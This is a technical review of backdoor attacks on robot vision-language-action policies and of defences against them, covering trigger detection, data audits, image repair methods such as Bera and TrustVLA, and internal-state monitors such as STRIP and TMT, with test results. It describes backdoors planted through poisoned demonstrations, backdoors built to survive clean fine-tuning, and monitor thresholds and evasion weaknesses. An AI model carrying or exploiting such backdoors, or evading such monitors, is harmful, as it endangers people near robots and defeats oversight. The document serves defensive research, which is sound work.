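Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels, which were still correct, unchanged. A network trained on the result leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet model towards the label "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data.

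An attacker and someone who likes cats in hats could each produce the same dataset with the hats. A detector that receives only the files must classify both copies the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal proof, but this argument seems hard to dispute.

Existing detectors work because they make further assumptions, such as that poisoned examples produce different activations in the network from clean ones, or that the trigger is small. An auditor of robot data usually has information that an image collection lacks, such as what the robot was told to do and who made the recording. The argument doesn't rule out using this information.

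### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is anything an example either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a mug. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, scored by how strongly it favours their given label, when *k* of the training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

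*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

Suppose *p* examples contain the trigger and the defender trains models on random subsets, each with a share α of the data. A subset then contains *k* = α*p* examples with the trigger on average. The defender assumes that, at this *k*, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature that occurs in exactly *p* examples. A mug in five episodes is therefore compared with other features that occur in five episodes, and not with the table, which is in all of them.

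Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly on random halves of the data. From these they built datamodels, formulas that predict a network's output on one image from the list of images it trained on. They then searched for groups of training images that strongly support each other's labels. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones.

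The assumption held at first in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and training on half the dataset was enough for the model to learn the backdoor completely. Adding more poisoned images changed nothing, so the measured strength was about zero. It was high when the team trained on 30% of the data instead. An effective backdoor must be strong at some value of *k*, but the defender has to measure its strength at that value.

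Results from robots suggest that this value can be hard to hit. Between five and ten poisoned demonstrations, GoBA's success rate rose by about nine percentage points per demonstration, partly because more tasks were poisoned. Between ten and 50, it rose by less than half a point per demonstration. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment with a trigger word, one poisoned episode barely changed the predicted joint angles, while three changed them drastically. If a defender trained models on random halves of that dataset, only about one in eight halves would contain all three episodes. Zhang and colleagues report results only for five poisoned episodes, which doesn't show how quickly their backdoor strengthened as episodes were added.

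A trigger also probably wouldn't be stronger than every equally common feature in a large pool. If only five episodes show how to open a jar, a policy can't learn to open jars without them, so "jar" is a very strong feature. Khaddaj and colleagues' own example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog. A pool of a thousand community datasets probably contains many such cases, and the method would flag them along with the poison. The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature is more plausible for 50 recordings of one task in one workshop.

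Most developers can't train 100,000 policies, which would take a single graphics processor more than 11 years at one hour each. *DataMIL* (2025) applies datamodels to robot imitation learning, but uses them to select useful demonstrations, not to detect backdoors. An auditor who already suspects a particular mug can instead retrain once without the episodes that show it. If the misbehaviour disappears, those episodes probably caused it, but the test doesn't show whether anyone intended that.

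### Does intent matter?

Tao and colleagues regard planted and accidental backdoors as equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. An accidental correlation can also do harm without an attacker, as in the bookshelf experiment by Agia and colleagues, where a white background led the robot to make a book fall. On this view, a developer should remove any unsafe dependence on an object, whatever its origin.

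Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *EX-RAY* that it matters whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally. They say that honest developers shouldn't be blamed for inevitable weaknesses, and that a scanner that keeps flagging clean models is of little use. In one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural weaknesses that were hard to tell from planted ones. They would reject a model with a planted backdoor as malicious, but would use one with natural weaknesses cautiously or improve its training data.

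When the data come from strangers, intent also affects whether to trust a contributor's remaining episodes, because someone who planted one trigger may have planted others and no audit can test every object. A robot that drops its load near a mug is just as unsafe if the correlation is accidental, so the repair shouldn't wait until intent is established.

### What could show intent

A policy that ignores its instruction is weak evidence of tampering, because the unpoisoned policies tested by Fang, Feng and colleagues often did the same. A demonstration that contradicts its instruction is better evidence. In the wiping example, every recording shows the right action for its instruction, so the mug only duplicates information the instruction already gives. In a poisoned screw-sorting episode, the instruction and the rest of the scene call for placing the screw in a container, and only the trigger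 object predicts the drop. A policy that has learned an accidental shortcut also tends to perform a task that someone taught it, whereas dropping a screw halfway through a lift is not part of any intended task.

Honest operators drop things too, so the auditor has to look for a pattern. Suppose 10 of 500 demonstrations contain a mistake, and a certain mug appears in five demonstrations, all of them among those ten. If mistakes were unrelated to the mug, the chance of this would be about one in a billion. Even if the auditor checked 40 such objects, the chance of finding one that fit this pattern would be about one in 25 million. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but the cause could still be innocent. The mug may have blocked the arm, or one tired operator may have recorded all five demonstrations in the same afternoon.

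An anomaly that appears in only one contributor's recordings could be a planted trigger or an ordinary quirk of that person's setup. The best way to tell is to compare that person's recordings with each other, because the table, camera and robot stay the same. A mug that appears only in the episodes with dropped screws is much more suspicious than one that is always on the table, which is probably just the contributor's own mug.

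Signs of image editing can add to the evidence that a trigger was planted, if the contributor presented the recordings as untouched. Editing alone proves little because it can have a legitimate purpose. Xing and colleagues, for example, swapped objects between images to make a policy rely less on shortcuts.

The trained model may also contain evidence. EX-RAY starts with a trigger, found by another scanner, that makes a network mistake class V for class T. It looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, such that swapping their values makes the network classify V as T and T as V. It then finds the neurons through which the trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger imitates a normal feature of T, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. On TrojAI's image classifiers, this removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but raised the share of missed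 backdoors by up to 30%. Applied to a robot, the method would need trusted examples of normal behaviour, and it would probably classify the mug as natural if the mug also appeared in those examples.

A planted trigger may show none of these signs if the planted behaviour fits the instruction and the object was really on the table. As with the cats in hats, only evidence from outside the dataset, such as the contributor's messages, could then show what the contributor intended.

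## Can the trigger be located in the camera image while the robot runs?

Software can stop a trigger from working while the robot runs if it can find the part of the camera image that causes the wrong behavior. It paints over that part and gives the policy the altered image. With the mug painted over, the policy should sort the screws as usual. In principle, this works however the backdoor got into the policy, and it doesn't require the training data, a list of candidate objects, or knowing whether anyone planted a trigger.

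### From road signs to robots

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) locates triggers in images while an image classifier runs. It maps which parts of an image contribute most to the network's decision, covers the most influential part with a plain box, and uses a second network to fill the box with something plausible. For example, it turns an image of a stop sign with a flower sticker into one of an ordinary stop sign. In the main tests, attack success fell from 100% to nearly zero. Filling the box was necessary because leaving it blank could lower the classifier's performance by as much as 10%.

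Februus relies on the trigger being the most influential thing in the image, which is reasonable when a small sticker overrides a whole stop sign. But the most influential thing in a robot's normal camera image is often the object it is about to grasp, and painting over that object would make the robot fail. A defence for robots therefore has to distinguish abnormal influence from normal influence.

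Recent defences for robots look for this difference inside the policy. A VLA model typically divides the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. Its layers use attention, which sets how much each token influences every other token, so a defender can measure how much attention each patch receives.

### Odd patches that attract attention

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, compared attention in backdoored policies with and without the trigger. The patterns were much the same in the early layers, but in the deep layers attention moved from the task objects to the trigger. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in models that take images and text, in which the trigger's patches draw attention away from the text.

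Li, Fu and colleagues used this to build a defence called Bera:

1. Take about a fifth of the successful episodes without a trigger and collect the final-layer vector of every image patch. Compute the average μ and covariance Σ of these vectors.
2. For each patch of a new image, with vector *b*, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (*b* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*b* − μ). Flag the patch if this exceeds a threshold.
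3. In each layer from the middle of the network to the end, sort the patches into six groups by the attention they receive, and keep the group that receives the most.
4. Treat a patch as part of a trigger only if step 2 flagged it and step 3 kept it in at least one layer.
5. Mask those patches and have a separate network reconstruct them from the rest of the image. The policy acts on the result.

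The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a vector is, given how much clean vectors vary. If clean vectors have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction but 9 in the second. This helps because the triggers' vectors lay close to the clean ones, so an ordinary distance could easily fail to separate them.

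Distance alone would also flag innocent patches. With a threshold that 99% of clean patches pass, a grid of 256 patches would have two or three false flags per image, and the attention test should remove most of them. (Li, Fu and colleagues chose six groups to match the six joints of the robot arm, although the number of joints has no obvious connection to how attention is spread over an image.)

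Bera needs clean, successful episodes for the reference and for training the reconstruction network. It also needs access to the policy's vectors and attention maps while the robot runs, but it doesn't retrain the policy.

The tests ran two models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, on real robots doing four tasks, including grasping a drink can and shaking hands. The planted behaviour was a hazardous movement, such as hitting the table, and attack success was the share of triggered trials in which the robot made that movement. The main trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera view. Over 30 trials per task, Bera cut average attack success from 93% to 5% on OpenVLA and from 93% to 8% on DexGraspVLA. Average task success without the trigger fell by two or three percentage points.

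The robot may still fail its task even when the hazardous movement is prevented. With the trigger in view and Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed the task in 74% of trials on average, compared with 86% without the trigger. The best competing defence achieved 34%.

A checkerboard is also easy to detect because little else on a table looks like one. Bera blocked fewer attacks when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which Li, Fu and colleagues attribute to the cap fitting the scene. This could happen because Bera builds its reference from clean episodes. If bottle caps appear in those episodes, their vectors are part of the normal range, and step 2 may not flag another one. Bera would therefore probably do worse with an everyday object than it did with the checkerboard.

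### Hiding a region to test it

Bera removes whatever is both unusual and prominent, without checking whether it influenced the policy. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this. Three researchers worked on both, so the two defences don't come from independent teams.

TrustVLA begins with a measure of uncertainty for each patch at each layer. It passes the patch's vector through the part of the model that normally scores possible output tokens, and adds up the exponentials of the scores to get the total evidence *E*. If the model's vocabulary has *V* entries, the uncertainty is

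*V* / (*E* + 2*V*)

A patch's uncertainty is 0.5 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Uncertainty normally varies from patch to patch, but in the backdoored policies that Fu and colleagues studied, the trigger made it nearly uniform. They attribute this to the trigger adding a similar component to the evidence for every patch, which makes the differences between patches relatively small. For example, two patches with evidence *V* and 3*V* have uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. Adding 10*V* to the evidence for both lowers their uncertainties to 0.077 and 0.067, so the gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.01.

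The full method has six steps:

1. From clean episodes, measure the normal range of five statistics that describe uncertainty and evidence across the layers. Combine them into a score *R*, and set a threshold τ slightly above the usual clean scores.
2. Compute *R* for each new image. If it is no higher than τ, let the policy act on the original image.
3. Otherwise, find the patches whose share of attention rises most in the late layers compared with all layers. Form compact regions around them, covering at most 16 of the 256 patches.
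4. Hide each region temporarily and compute *R* again. Reject the region unless *R* returns to τ or below.
5. Among the remaining regions, choose one that lowers the score a lot for its size. Fill it in from its surroundings and give the policy the repaired image.
6. If no region passes, report a fault so that the robot can stop.

The comparison in step 3 helps keep task objects from being mistaken for the trigger, because a cup that the robot has to pick up may attract attention throughout the network, not just at the end. Step 4 hides the suspected region and checks whether the abnormal score disappears. Passing this test shows only that the region causes the abnormal score. In an ablation study with a BadVLA backdoor, the robots completed 74% of triggered tasks when the defense used only attention to choose which region to hide, and 88% with the full procedure.

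TrustVLA needs only a modest amount of clean data and no poisoned examples. In a test on saved measurements, its false-alarm rate was 17% when thresholds were set from five clean samples and 2.5% when they were set from 40. The defender needs access to the policy's internal vectors and attention weights, so a customer who can only send images to a vendor's server cannot use TrustVLA.

On clean images, the computation adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to an action query, and the policy itself takes a little over 100 milliseconds. Searching for a region takes longer, probably about 0.4 seconds per search judging by the published averages. That delay could matter for a fast-moving arm.

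### Tests on BadVLA and INFUSE

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on the backdoor from *BadVLA* and on INFUSE, which poses a harder problem for a factory that downloads a model. The INFUSE attacker controls the base model only before its release. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore designed the backdoor to survive a customer's later fine-tuning on clean demonstrations.

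The trigger was an everyday object such as a blue mug. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, OpenVLA completed 92% to 98% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The average attack success rate, calculated with the formula from *BadVLA*, was 95.3%. It was 85.9% on π0.5 and 79.8% on a real Franka arm. The same fine-tuning mostly removed the BadVLA backdoor, which had success rates of 32%, 45% and 37%.

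The change on the real arm is smaller than the figure suggests, because the policy completed only 28% of its tasks without the trigger, about the same as an unpoisoned policy, and 5% with it. Still, the LIBERO results show that a factory can't assume its own clean training has removed a backdoor.

Fu and colleagues define the remaining attack success as the share of normal task success that is lost when the trigger is present:

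(success without trigger − success with trigger) / success without trigger

Without a defence, this was between 99% and 100% in every setting. The table gives the values with TrustVLA running, for LIBERO's four suites.

| Backdoored policy | Spatial relations | Different objects | Different goals | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA with BadVLA | 0.6% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
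| OpenVLA with INFUSE | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| π0.5 with BadVLA | 0.4% | 6.0% | 11.8% | 24.1% | 10.6% |

On OpenVLA, TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA rollouts and all 2,000 triggered INFUSE rollouts. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean rollouts. By comparison, compressing the images or adding random noise left both backdoors fully effective.

With BadVLA, most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong region. When Fu and colleagues gave the software the trigger's true location, OpenVLA completed 96% of triggered tasks, almost as many as without a trigger. It completed 90% when the software had to find the region itself. Crowded scenes were the hardest. In a smaller test of 50 triggered rollouts on the long tasks, all five failures occurred in two tasks that required placing objects close to others, such as a mug and a pudding beside a plate.

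Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a real arm running π0.5, with a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple wooden block. The tasks were to put toy strawberries in a bowl and to stack an orange and a red block on a plate. The purple block reduced success to 1 of 30 rollouts in each task. With TrustVLA, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 strawberry rollouts and 24 of 30 stacking rollouts, close to the 17 and 28 without the trigger. The stacking task was a fairly demanding test because the software had to hide the purple block and leave the other two visible. The real-arm trials are also better evidence about physical triggers than the simulations, where at least some triggers were patches in the image.

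However, the backdoored policy was not very good at picking strawberries even without the trigger. Even a perfect repair of the image would therefore not have restored the performance of an unpoisoned version, which succeeded in 26 of 30 rollouts.

### Cleaning only the background

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method to protect their screw-sorting robots. Their software uses clean demonstrations to separate the objects involved in the task from the rest of the workspace. It then uses the policy's attention maps to look for suspicious regions in the background and cleans those pixels before the policy receives the image. The defender also needs access to the attention maps, but doesn't have to retrain the policy.

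A false alarm should do little harm because the software never alters the screws or containers. Bera and TrustVLA have no such protected area, so they could in principle paint over the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

With the trigger present and the defence running, the robot completed the sorting task in all five rollouts. With so few rollouts, the true success rate could be as low as 48% at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues also counted the attack as successful in one of five rollouts, which is odd if the robot completed the task every time. The arm may have dropped a screw and picked it up again, or the two counts may come from different runs. Even so, after fine-tuning on clean data, the alternative they tried, the robot did not complete the task in any rollout.

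The defence had little effect on the robot's speed. On a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. On a small onboard computer, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it.

These conditions favoured the defence, because the same team planted the backdoor and put the trigger outside the task area, which is the area the defence searches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the software would not detect a trigger on a task object or on the arm itself, and that it doesn't cover trigger phrases in written instructions. They expect triggers on moving objects to be less reliable for the attacker, since the arm often blocks the camera's view of them.

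### Triggers that are hard to cut out

All of these defences assume that the trigger occupies a small region that the policy can do without.

**Large triggers.** TrustVLA hides regions that cover at most 6% of the image, so it can't hide the whole trigger if the trigger takes up more than that. Suppose a mug is 8 centimetres wide and 10 high, and the camera has a square image and a 60-degree field of view. The mug covers about 2% of the image at a distance of 60 centimetres and 15% at 20 centimetres, a normal distance for a camera on the robot's wrist. TrustVLA could therefore hide the whole mug only in the more distant view. Hiding part of the mug might be enough to stop the backdoor, but this would have to be tested.

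A defender can allow larger regions to be removed, but the software must then invent more of the picture. When Doan and colleagues enlarged a Post-it trigger on road signs, accuracy after repair began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image, and dropped to 81% at 25%. The attack still succeeded less than 2% of the time, so the software could still remove a large trigger, even though it could not always restore what was behind it.

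**Task objects.** If a robot's job is to pick up a cup, and the trigger is that cup turned upside down, software can't hide the trigger from the robot without also hiding the cup it needs to pick up. An and colleagues have built triggers of this kind, using the states of objects that belong in the scene. Fu and colleagues say that TrustVLA should respond to such triggers by stopping the robot, and don't claim that it can restore the task. Stopping is safe in many workplaces, but it still lets an attacker halt production.

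**Objects that the backdoor makes the robot handle.** The box in GoBA is easier to remove in principle, because the robot doesn't need it for its assigned task, but the attack is harder to detect. In independent tests, *TMT* found that TrustVLA's detector caught every BadVLA rollout but few GoBA rollouts, and none on a real arm. TrustVLA doesn't search for a region to paint over if the detector's score stays below the threshold, so it never looks for the box in the rollouts it misses. Zhang and colleagues' software might do better, since a box that is absent from the clean demonstrations should count as background, but nobody appears to have tried it.

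A trigger made of several objects may be no harder to disable than a single object. Han and colleagues used two traffic cones, and hiding either one would break the pattern. Doan and colleagues tested their software on a sticker trigger made of separate pieces, and it cut attack success from 100% to 0.3%. But if the trigger is an arrangement of the task objects themselves, removing any of them would interfere with the task. When the trigger is the arm's starting pose, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues, there is no added object to remove.

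Fu and colleagues list other limits, including large changes in the robot's surroundings and attackers who train a backdoor to keep the scores normal. In a small trial of 100 triggered rollouts, TrustVLA detected two backdoors trained in this way, but they don't claim that it would withstand a determined attempt to evade it.

Repairing the image, even perfectly, doesn't remove the mug from the table, and a policy that can't see the mug may move the arm straight into it. Success rates don't capture this risk because they count completed tasks, not objects knocked over along the way. If a short interruption is acceptable, it would be safer to stop the robot and show an operator the highlighted region. The operator can then remove the mug, and anyone with the training data can check which demonstrations contain it.

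## Can a monitor of the policy's internal states catch an activated backdoor?

If stopping the robot is acceptable, the defender only needs to detect that the backdoor is active, ideally before the arm drops anything, and doesn't have to find the trigger mug in the camera image. One way is to test how much the model's output changes when the image is altered. Another is to check whether the model's internal vectors still look normal.

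### Blending the image with others

A trigger that works on any image should keep working when a second, half-transparent image covers it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this to detect triggers while an image classifier is running:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of 100 clean images.
2. Have the network classify every blend and compute the entropy of its answer, −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the probability it gives to class *i*.
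3. Average the 100 entropies and flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

With ten classes, the entropy is 0 bits when the network assigns all the probability to one class and 3.3 bits when it assigns every class the same probability. When a handwritten 8 is blended with a 3, the network spreads the probability over several classes. If the 8 carries a trigger for the class "7", the network assigns a high probability to "7" whatever the other digit is.

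The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. With that setting, STRIP was tested five times on digital triggers and missed 1.85% of triggered images in one test and none in the other four. It also detected a digital cartoon figure that covered the whole image, a trigger too large for Neural Cleanse to detect.

Wenger and colleagues tried STRIP on their face-recognition networks, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. It caught 41% of the photographs with sunglasses, 39% of those with white tape or a bandana, 34% with dot stickers, and 21% and 11% with the two tattoos. They think real objects fade too much when STRIP blends the photograph with others, so the network gives varied answers, as it would for a clean photograph. Digital triggers with bright, distinctive pixels remain visible.

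The poor result for the tattoos, which are small and thin, fits this explanation. But faintness can't be the whole problem, because Gao and colleagues missed only 0.1% of triggers that were 90% transparent. They had trained the network on transparent triggers, while the face networks had learned from solid objects, so perhaps STRIP works when the network has learned to respond to triggers as faint as those left in the blend.

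A robot policy outputs movements instead of class probabilities, so a defender needs another way to measure how much its output changes. Running the policy many times per image may also be too slow for a moving arm.

### Learning what normal processing looks like

In October 2026, *TMT* described a detector of the same name that monitors the vectors inside a VLA policy at every query, when the policy receives an image and produces a chunk of actions. The defender needs access to these vectors and a set of trusted rollouts, successful or not, without the trigger. The defender doesn't need triggered examples or a clean copy of the policy.

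TMT trains two models on the trusted rollouts. One learns the normal structure of the tokens that enter the policy's main network. Let *X* be these tokens, *N* vectors of *d* numbers each. During training, the software mixes them with random noise ε,

*Z* = (1 − *t*)*X* + *t*ε

with *t* chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the token model *f* learns to predict ε − *X* from the mixture. It also receives *c*, the average token of the previous query, as context. When the robot is running, the software sets *t* to 0, so the model receives the tokens without noise. The noise averages zero, so the best prediction is then −*X*, and the anomaly score is the size of the error:

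‖*X* + *f*(*X*, 0; *c*)‖² / (*Nd*)

In effect, the token model has to reproduce the tokens with their signs reversed, and it should do this well only for tokens like those it was trained on.

In the backdoored policies, triggered tokens shifted away from the clean ones, but the two groups overlapped. TMT therefore has a second model, which learns how the tokens normally change from one layer of the policy to the next. If *H*ₗ is the set of tokens at layer *l*, the layer model predicts

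(*H*ₗ₊₁ − *H*ₗ) / σₗ

from *H*ₗ, where σₗ adjusts for the fact that some layers change the tokens more than others. Its score is the average of the largest prediction errors, so a few badly predicted tokens can raise it even if the rest are normal.

Each model has its own threshold, set from additional trusted rollouts. For the token model, the software takes the highest score in each rollout, finds the 99th percentile of these scores, and adds a margin. The monitor raises an alarm if either model's score crosses its threshold.

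The trusted rollouts must be free of the trigger, which is hard to guarantee when the trigger could be an ordinary mug. A defender can reduce this risk by clearing the workspace of everything the task doesn't need before recording the rollouts.

### The first incident

The layer model monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, and TMT can't choose that pair until the backdoor has been active once. The policy first runs on tasks from the trusted rollouts. When the token model flags a rollout and the layer errors are abnormal too, TMT treats this as a backdoor incident. It then selects the pair with the largest abnormal error and monitors that pair from then on, including on new tasks.

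This matters for the results on GoBA, whose trigger is a box. On tasks new to the detector, the token model alone caught 0.6% of triggered rollouts and the layer model caught 83.4%. If the box first appeared during a new task, before any incident, TMT would almost certainly miss it. On familiar tasks the token model caught 95.4%, so TMT could usually select the layers after a first appearance there. But a false alarm that passed both checks could make the software monitor the wrong layers.

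### Detectors borrowed from failure prediction

*TMT* compares the detector with ten others. Five come from research on anomalies and ordinary robot failures where, as with backdoors, nobody can collect examples of everything that might go wrong. These five learn what normal data look like and flag whatever differs.

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks to score how unfamiliar an input is. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to imitate its output on familiar data. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar data, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogpZO, a method developed for robots, in which a network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. The network turns an unfamiliar observation into an unusually long vector.

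However, general-purpose robots often meet new tasks, and *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLA models, calls it overly restrictive to treat every unseen scenario as a failure. In its tests, RND and LogpZO overfitted to their training tasks.

The FIPER detector, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by raising an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain over several queries. TMT instead raises an alarm if either of its two models flags the rollout. On the new GoBA tasks, the token model flagged 1.1% of clean rollouts, the layer model flagged 7.4%, and together they flagged 8.6%. The combined rate is the sum of the two, allowing for rounding, so the models never flagged the same clean rollout. Requiring both models to flag a rollout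 would have removed every false alarm, but also nearly every detection.

Two of the remaining competitors are Deep SVDD, which measures the distance from the centre of the normal data, and ReDiffuser, which also uses RND. The other five are backdoor detectors: STRIP; TrustVLA (the detection step of the image-repair method described above); TeCo, which corrupts the image in various ways until the output changes; DeDe, which tries to reconstruct the input; and DUP-MS, which looks for unusual vectors and unusual changes between layers.

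### Eleven detectors on new tasks

The tests used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's ten long tasks. Each detector was trained on clean rollouts of three tasks and then tested on detecting triggered rollouts in other tasks. In a second test, the detectors were trained on clean rollouts of all the tasks. Of the three backdoors, only GoBA used an object as its trigger. BadVLA used a white patch, and DropVLA used a digital red dot combined with the word "carefully".

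The table gives the results for GoBA. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered rollout gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | AUC, new tasks | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected, all tasks known | False alarms, all tasks known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 0.98 | 83.4% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
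| STRIP | 0.94 | 4.0% | 0% | 80.4% | 3.0% |
| DUP-MS | 0.84 | 4.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 62.8% |
| TeCo | 0.66 | 5.7% | 0.9% | 68.0% | 49.8% |
| DeDe | 0.63 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 66.8% | 5.0% |
| ReDiffuser | 0.63 | 15.1% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.34 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 61.8% | 4.0% |
| FIPER | 0.30 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 3.8% |
| TrustVLA | 0.27 | 18.0% | 50.9% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| RND | 0.19 | 0.6% | 37.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% |
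| LogpZO | 0.14 | 0.3% | 41.4% | 99.6% | 11.6% |

On new tasks, TMT far outperformed every other detector. Deep SVDD had the next-highest detection rate, but it flagged clean rollouts as often as those with an activated backdoor.

The comparison calls for some caution. *TMT* describes it as post hoc, and the team that designed TMT also adapted all ten competitors, nine of which were not made to detect backdoors in VLA models. They used only the part of FIPER that detects unfamiliar observations, so the table doesn't test the two-sign rule that Römer and colleagues consider essential. Their version of RND received the robot's joint state but no camera images, so it could detect only strange movements, not strange objects. TMT also had the advantage of using an earlier incident to choose its layers.

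The team also attacked two other policies with GoBA. TMT detected 88% of triggered rollouts on π0.5 with no false alarms, and 83% on VLA-Adapter with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The competing detectors were much less consistent, with FIPER catching 87% on π0.5 but 31% on VLA-Adapter, and ReDiffuser catching 14% on π0.5 but 80% on VLA-Adapter. A detector that works on one policy may therefore miss most triggered rollouts on another, even against the same kind of attack.

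### A good ranking with a bad threshold

STRIP ranked triggered and clean rollouts almost correctly (AUC 0.94) but detected only 4% of the attacks, because its threshold was set on three tasks and was far too strict for the others. When the defender had clean rollouts from all the tasks, the detection rate rose to 80.4%. The AUC hardly changed (0.95), so the improvement came mostly from a better threshold.

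RND and LogpZO made the opposite error on unfamiliar tasks, flagging about 40% of clean rollouts. Their AUCs were also well below 0.5, which means that clean rollouts of new tasks usually got higher anomaly scores than triggered ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that ranking. Triggered rollouts may have scored lower because a GoBA robot repeats the same simple movement of a box in every one, while the clean rollouts consist of several long tasks that are new to the detector.

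Robot researchers often set alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of known successful rollouts to limit the false-alarm rate. The limit is guaranteed only if new successful rollouts come from the same distribution. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that, for one standard version of the method, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% of runs on new ones.

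Their own method, which limits missed failures as well as false alarms, met the false-alarm target on new tasks in 40% to 86% of the runs for which it set a threshold. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, it set no threshold because the data couldn't support the requested rates, which is a useful warning to get before the robot starts work. But the method is calibrated on recorded failures. Calibrating it for a backdoor would require recordings of the trigger activating the backdoor, which the defender doesn't have.

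A factory whose robot does a fixed list of jobs can avoid much of this problem by recording clean rollouts of every job. When all tasks were known, even RND caught 85.8% of GoBA rollouts with 3.4% false alarms. A better threshold for new tasks would be of limited help with STRIP, because its AUC was only 0.62 on π0.5 and 0.50 on VLA-Adapter.

### Attacks with a coherent goal

On new tasks, TrustVLA caught every BadVLA rollout with a 0.6% false alarm rate, much as Fu and colleagues had found in their own tests. On GoBA, it flagged clean rollouts more often than triggered ones. The threshold was not the problem, because TrustVLA's AUC on GoBA was only 0.33 even when it had learned from all the tasks. ReDiffuser also caught every BadVLA rollout on new tasks, but only 15% of the GoBA ones.

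*TMT* suggests that the difference comes from how the robot behaves. Under BadVLA, the arm drifts as if it were malfunctioning, whereas under GoBA each movement looks normal on its own.

How the attackers trained the policies probably also matters. BadVLA's training objective pushes the policy's representations of triggered images away from those of clean ones, which creates the kind of abnormality an internal monitor is designed to detect. An attacker who only contributes data relies on ordinary training, whose objective doesn't explicitly push these representations apart. A perfect score against BadVLA is therefore little evidence that a monitor would catch a backdoor from poisoned demonstrations.

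Unlike the novelty detectors, *SAFE* learns from failed rollouts as well as successful ones. *SAFE* found that when VLA models fail, their internal vectors tend to gather in the same region, even across different tasks. This makes it better suited to new tasks, but it might not help with GoBA, because a policy that is smoothly carrying out the attacker's task may look internally like one that is succeeding.

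A monitor may detect a backdoor that forces a single action too late to prevent that action. When TMT caught a GoBA rollout on OpenVLA-OFT, the alarm came an average of 0.3 queries after the trigger appeared, early enough to stop the arm on its way to the box. For DropVLA, TMT caught 73.6% of triggered rollouts with no false alarms, but took an average of 5.7 queries. DropVLA is designed to open the gripper almost at once, so many of those alarms would probably come after the object had fallen.

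### A test on a real arm

TMT also trained a GoBA backdoor into π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, with an eggplant as the trigger for picking up a knife. The detectors were trained on clean rollouts of two pick-and-place tasks and tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT caught every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms.

So did RND. This is the best evidence so far that an internal monitor can catch a backdoor with a real object as its trigger, but it doesn't show that TMT's more complicated method is necessary. Five of the nine detectors in this test had an AUC of 1, which means that some threshold would have separated the triggered rollouts from the clean ones perfectly. With the thresholds they actually had, DUP-MS raised false alarms in 67% of clean rollouts and LogpZO missed a third of the attacks. (The team left out STRIP and TeCo because they were too slow for the arm.)

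If RND again received only the robot's joint state, it must have detected the attack from the arm's movement, not from the eggplant. It may have done so because reaching for a knife was very different from the movements in these four tasks. A reach planted by an attacker would stand out less in a workshop where the robot handles dozens of objects in different places.

The reported false-alarm rates are consistent with a total of 60 clean rollouts. Even with zero alarms in 60 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%, which could be a serious problem when attacks are rare.

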